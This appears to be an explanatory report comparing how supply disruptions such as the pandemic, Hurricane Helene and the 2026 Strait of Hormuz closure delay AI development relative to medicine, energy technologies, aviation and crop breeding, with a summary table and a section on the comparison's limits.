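In 2019 the FDA counted the factories that made active ingredients for the American drug market. Only 28% were in the United States, with 26% in the European Union, 18% in India and 13% in China. The FDA counted factories rather than output, and Indian drug makers buy about two thirds of their imported ingredients from China, so these figures understate the dependence on China. When the pandemic began, India restricted exports of 26 ingredients and medicines, including paracetamol. It lifted most of the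 restrictions about a month later.

Cheap materials protect chipmakers in a shortage, but low prices make shortages of old, off-patent drugs more likely. Hospitals buy these drugs on contracts that reward the cheapest supplier, so manufacturers earn too little to keep spare factories. In late 2022, American inspectors found serious faults at an Indian plant that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a common cancer drug. The shortage that followed lasted until June 2024. Many cancer trials give cisplatin alongside a new drug or compare the two, so a shortage can delay research as well as treatment.

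### An AI-designed drug still needs patients

AI can shorten the search for a promising molecule, but clinical trials still take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and in September 2026 it gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Trials for this disease usually follow each patient for about a year to see whether the lungs keep getting worse, and faster computers cannot shorten that period.

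Longer projects are also more likely to run into a disruption. If a disruption has a 4% chance of happening each year, there is a 15% chance that it happens during a four-year medical trial and a little over a 1% chance that it happens during a four-month AI project. So even if it would delay both projects by the same number of months, each medical product would be more likely to be delayed.

### One hurricane and two factories

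In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped the quartz mines around Spruce Pine, in western North Carolina, and a factory in a neighbouring county where Baxter, a medical supplier, made intravenous (IV) fluids. Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies* reports that Spruce Pine supplies up to 90% of the world's ultra-pure quartz, which wafer makers need for their crucibles. Baxter's factory made 60% of America's IV fluids, or 1.5 million bags a day, according to Reuters.

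Both quartz companies suspended work on 26 September, as Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024) reported. One of them, Sibelco, found only minor damage and had not lost its finished stock, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. It restarted production and shipments on 10 October (ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene*). The effect on AI was probably close to zero, because wafer makers had quartz and crucibles in stock. Even if no new AI chips had been made during those two weeks, AI would have fallen about five days behind.

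The supply of IV fluids took far longer to recover. By November 2024, about 86% of American healthcare providers were reporting shortages, according to Medical Device Network, and hospitals postponed operations that could wait. Baxter had restarted all ten production lines by 28 January 2025 and returned to its pre-storm output in February, but it was still rationing supplies to customers while it rebuilt its stocks (Baxter, 2025). The FDA declared the shortage over in August 2025, more than ten months after the storm.

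The comparison between the two industries is imperfect because Baxter's factory had flooded, while the quartz mine mainly needed power and repaired roads. The products also differ in ways that would matter in any storm. IV fluid is mostly water, and if the average bag holds a litre, a month of the factory's output weighs 45,000 tonnes, which is more than hospitals can store. Each bag must also be sterile, so a new supplier needs regulatory approval.

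That approval came quickly in this case. HPN's *Hurricane Helene’s Supply Chain Shock* describes how the FDA let Baxter import fluids from its plants in six other countries. Other manufacturers also raised their output. An expert quoted in MedPage Today's *IV Fluid Shortage Likely to Extend Into Early 2025* thought the government's help had sped up the factory's recovery too. The need for approval usually slows medicine down, but a regulator that can waive its own rules can also reduce the effects of a disruption.

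### The Hormuz closure outside the chip industry

When the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, chipmakers found enough helium to keep working, but the closure affected other industries within days.

Plastics production was disrupted first. Asian plants make the basic chemicals for plastics from naphtha, a light oil product, and get more than 60% of it from the Middle East. Within a week of the first attacks, several had reduced output or told customers they could not deliver, according to Marine Link's *Asian Oil Refineries, Petrochemicals Cut Runs as MidEast Conflict Escalates* (2026). S&P Global reports that Middle Eastern naphtha shipments fell 83%, from 4.06 million tonnes in February to 692,000 in March. The Asian price of ethylene, the main building block of plastics, more than doubled in March.

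Asian buyers turned to the Mediterranean, North Africa and north-west Europe for naphtha, but bought only 6% more there than in February. The extra 41,000 tonnes replaced about 1% of the lost shipments. Chipmakers could replace Qatar's helium because they need so little of it, but no other region had millions of tonnes of naphtha to spare. Some plastic prices had begun to fall by late April but were still high.

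Fertiliser prices rose almost as fast. The Food Security Portal estimates that the closure put about a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade at risk. The price of urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, roughly doubled within weeks, then fell somewhat in May after China announced it would lift its export ban. By mid-September, more than six months after the strait closed, nitrogen prices were close to their prewar level, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026). Phosphate was still expensive because its makers need sulphur, which also comes from the Gulf.

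Prices recovered although the Gulf's own supply did not. Rahman (2026), in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, reported that fertiliser exports were still down 70% at the end of October. Oil exports recovered much further, partly because tankers had naval escorts (Strategic Energy Map, *Strait of Hormuz*, 2026) and because Saudi Arabia could pipe oil to the Red Sea.

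Harvests react slowly to fertiliser shortages. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reports that the United Nations' food agency still expected 2026 to bring the second-largest cereal harvest on record, but places the greater risk in 2027. Farmers who can't afford fertiliser at planting time will have smaller crops months later, even if the price falls after planting.

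Airlines had fuel but had to pay much more for it. Middle Eastern airlines flew half as many flights in March as a year earlier, according to Daily Sabah's *Airlines' summer holiday plans clouded by Iran war, jet fuel woes* (2026). Airlines cut worldwide capacity for May by about 3 percentage points, according to Fortune (2026). In June the industry's trade group, IATA, cut its forecast of airlines' combined profit for the year from $41 billion to $23 billion. It still expected passenger traffic to grow by 2.1%, according to PortCalls' *Costly fuel sends airline profits into a tailspin, says IATA*.

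Airlines have much less room than AI companies to absorb a rise in energy prices. IATA expected jet fuel to cost 69% more in 2026 than in 2025. If fuel is a quarter of an airline's costs, that increase raises its total costs by 17%, and airlines kept only 4.2% of their revenue as profit in 2025 (S&P Global's *Airline industry profits to halve in 2026 on Middle East fuel shock* (2026)). By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an AI accelerator by about 9%.

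Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners, like chip factories, depend on helium. They use about a quarter of the world's supply to cool their magnets, according to Health Policy Watch. In March, Euronews (2026) warned that hospitals might feel the shortage sooner than chipmakers, but Physics Today reported in April that suppliers give both high priority. Most modern scanners also seal in their helium and lose very little, so they keep working when new supplies stop, as installed AI accelerators do. New machines and repairs are more exposed to a shortage. More than 1,000 scanners that need much less helium are in use, but they are a small minority, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Iran conflict disrupts helium supply, raising healthcare concerns*.

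The losses Physics Today reported were in research. Laboratories in Japan without equipment to recycle helium had to shut down instruments, and a hospital research centre in Boston could get no liquid helium from its supplier. Researchers use some of these instruments to study the structure of proteins and drugs. The helium shortage may therefore have slowed medical research more than it disrupted patients' scans.

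It is unclear how soon this shortage could end. In April the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth expected production to take months to recover after the strait reopened, but in October he told Marketplace that the shortage would probably end as soon as the strait opened. On 3 December visible ship crossings were still only 6% of their prewar level (EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026)).

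### Energy technologies that gained from crises

An oil or gas shortage makes every alternative more attractive. After the oil shock of 1973, France decided to build nuclear power stations as fast as it could, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from less than a tenth to about three quarters by 1990. Japan and the United States began large programmes of solar research. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, developed an early rechargeable lithium battery.

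Much of this support disappeared when oil became cheap again in the 1980s. The American government cut its solar research budget, and Exxon gave up on lithium batteries. Sony brought the first lithium-ion battery to market in 1991, almost two decades after the oil shock that helped start the research.

The 1973 oil shock also helped to end a nuclear boom in the United States. Electricity demand grew more slowly, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, some of them after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The shock led to a nuclear boom in France, where a state-owned utility could borrow and build regardless.

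Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 prompted another rush away from gas. European Union countries installed about 41 gigawatts of solar power that year, 47% more than in 2021, according to the trade group SolarPower Europe. Installations had already grown by about a third the year before, so the war doesn't explain all of the increase. Belgium decided to keep two reactors running for ten more years. But French nuclear output fell by more than a fifth in 2022, mainly because engineers had found corrosion in the pipes of several reactors, which reduced the supply of nuclear power when Europe needed more of it.

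Technical progress did not speed up with installation. Battery use grew strongly in 2022, but the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose by 7% because lithium and other materials had become expensive. It was the first rise since the research firm BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. The price fell by 14% the following year, so the rise delayed the decline in cost by about a year.

It is too early to measure the effect of the 2026 shock. Nine months is enough time to install rooftop solar panels, but not to build a nuclear reactor or change a country's grid. Taiwan is still considering whether to restart a reactor.

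Solar power's supply chain is about as exposed as AI's. The IEA found in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels, and that share alone gives a concentration index of at least 6,400 by country. China also makes about three quarters of all lithium-ion batteries. But solar panels need no fuel and last 25 years or more, compared with about five for an AI accelerator, so an export ban would stop countries adding solar power but leave them most of what they already had.

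Nuclear power depends on a few suppliers and on public consent. Russia has more than 40% of the world's capacity to enrich uranium, and few companies can forge the largest reactor parts. A break in fuel supply would take time to shut reactors down, because they run for a year or more on one load and utilities can store enough for several years. However, recent Western reactors took a decade or more to build, and public consent can disappear quickly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months, and by September 2013 Japan had none in operation, although most of these reactors were undamaged.

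### Crop varieties and the calendar

Farming and crop breeding are the most exposed to weather. Breeders need about ten years to produce a new wheat variety, because they have to cross plants, select the best offspring and test them in the field over several seasons. If a drought or war stops them from planting on time, they can lose a whole year. They can grow up to six generations of wheat a year indoors under long hours of light, but they still have to run the final tests in fields.

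Genetically modified crops also need public permission. Scientists announced Golden Rice, which is modified to provide vitamin A, in 2000. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. This is a longer delay than any recorded disaster has caused for a computer chip.

Seeds are easy to copy and store, so breeders can protect themselves well against disruption by keeping duplicates elsewhere. During the Syrian civil war, an international crop research centre lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo. It had sent duplicates to a vault in the Norwegian Arctic, took some of them back in 2015, and regrew its collection in Lebanon and Morocco. Breeding is also spread across many public institutes and companies, although four firms sell around half of the world's commercial seed.

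### The technologies side by side

| | Concentration of inputs | Exposure to weather | Development cycle | Public permission | Buffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Very high for chips and packaging | Low for research; moderate for fabs and power | Months for a model; years for a fab | Little for research; local permits for data centers | Strong: money, installed chips, better algorithms |
| Medicine | High for many cheap drugs | Low for most research; high for some factories | Often ten years or more; under one for COVID-19 vaccines | Needed for every product | Weak for cheap drugs; emergency imports and approvals |
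| Solar and batteries | Very high, mostly in China | Low for manufacturing | Years for new designs; months for many installations | Mostly local | Strong: long-lived equipment; crises raise demand |
| Nuclear power | High for enrichment and large parts | Low to moderate | A decade or more | Very high | Stored fuel; weak against a loss of consent |
| Crop technology | Moderate for seed; high for fertiliser | Very high | About ten years | High for modified crops | Strong for seed; weak for a missed season |

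AI's inputs are at least as concentrated as those of the other technologies. AI differs most in that its development cycle is short and its research needs little permission. It would compare less favorably in the table if governments required approval before a model's release, as the MONITOR Act would.

Different crises slow different technologies most. The pandemic held up most medical trials while AI labs trained much larger models. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would probably slow AI more than medicine, because a trial needs patients, doctors and ordinary computers, and few drugs depend on leading-edge chips. A gas shortage raises costs for nearly everyone but increases demand for solar power.

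### How far to trust the comparison

Months of delay are hard to compare across these fields. The AI figures come from a formula based on computing power, while the six-week figure for medicine comes from a count of new trials, some of which would have failed or mattered little. METR can test a new model within weeks, so a serious slowdown in AI would soon become visible. In medicine, a trial that failed to start in 2020 might have produced a drug in 2029, but nobody will be able to identify the missing drug.

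There are also very few shocks that hit several technologies. Helene and the Hormuz closure are the best cases, but even there the industries lost different amounts. Airlines paid more for fuel while Asian plastics plants ran short of naphtha, so the smaller drop in flights does not prove that aviation is better protected. The pandemic comparison has a similar flaw, because the pandemic directly hit the hospitals that run trials but affected AI mostly through the chip market.

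AI's good record also comes from years when it was either a small buyer of chips or extremely well funded. Airlines with TSMC's profits could have outbid many other buyers for fuel. If investors lost interest in AI, labs would still have the short development cycle shown in the table, but much less of the money that has protected them so far.
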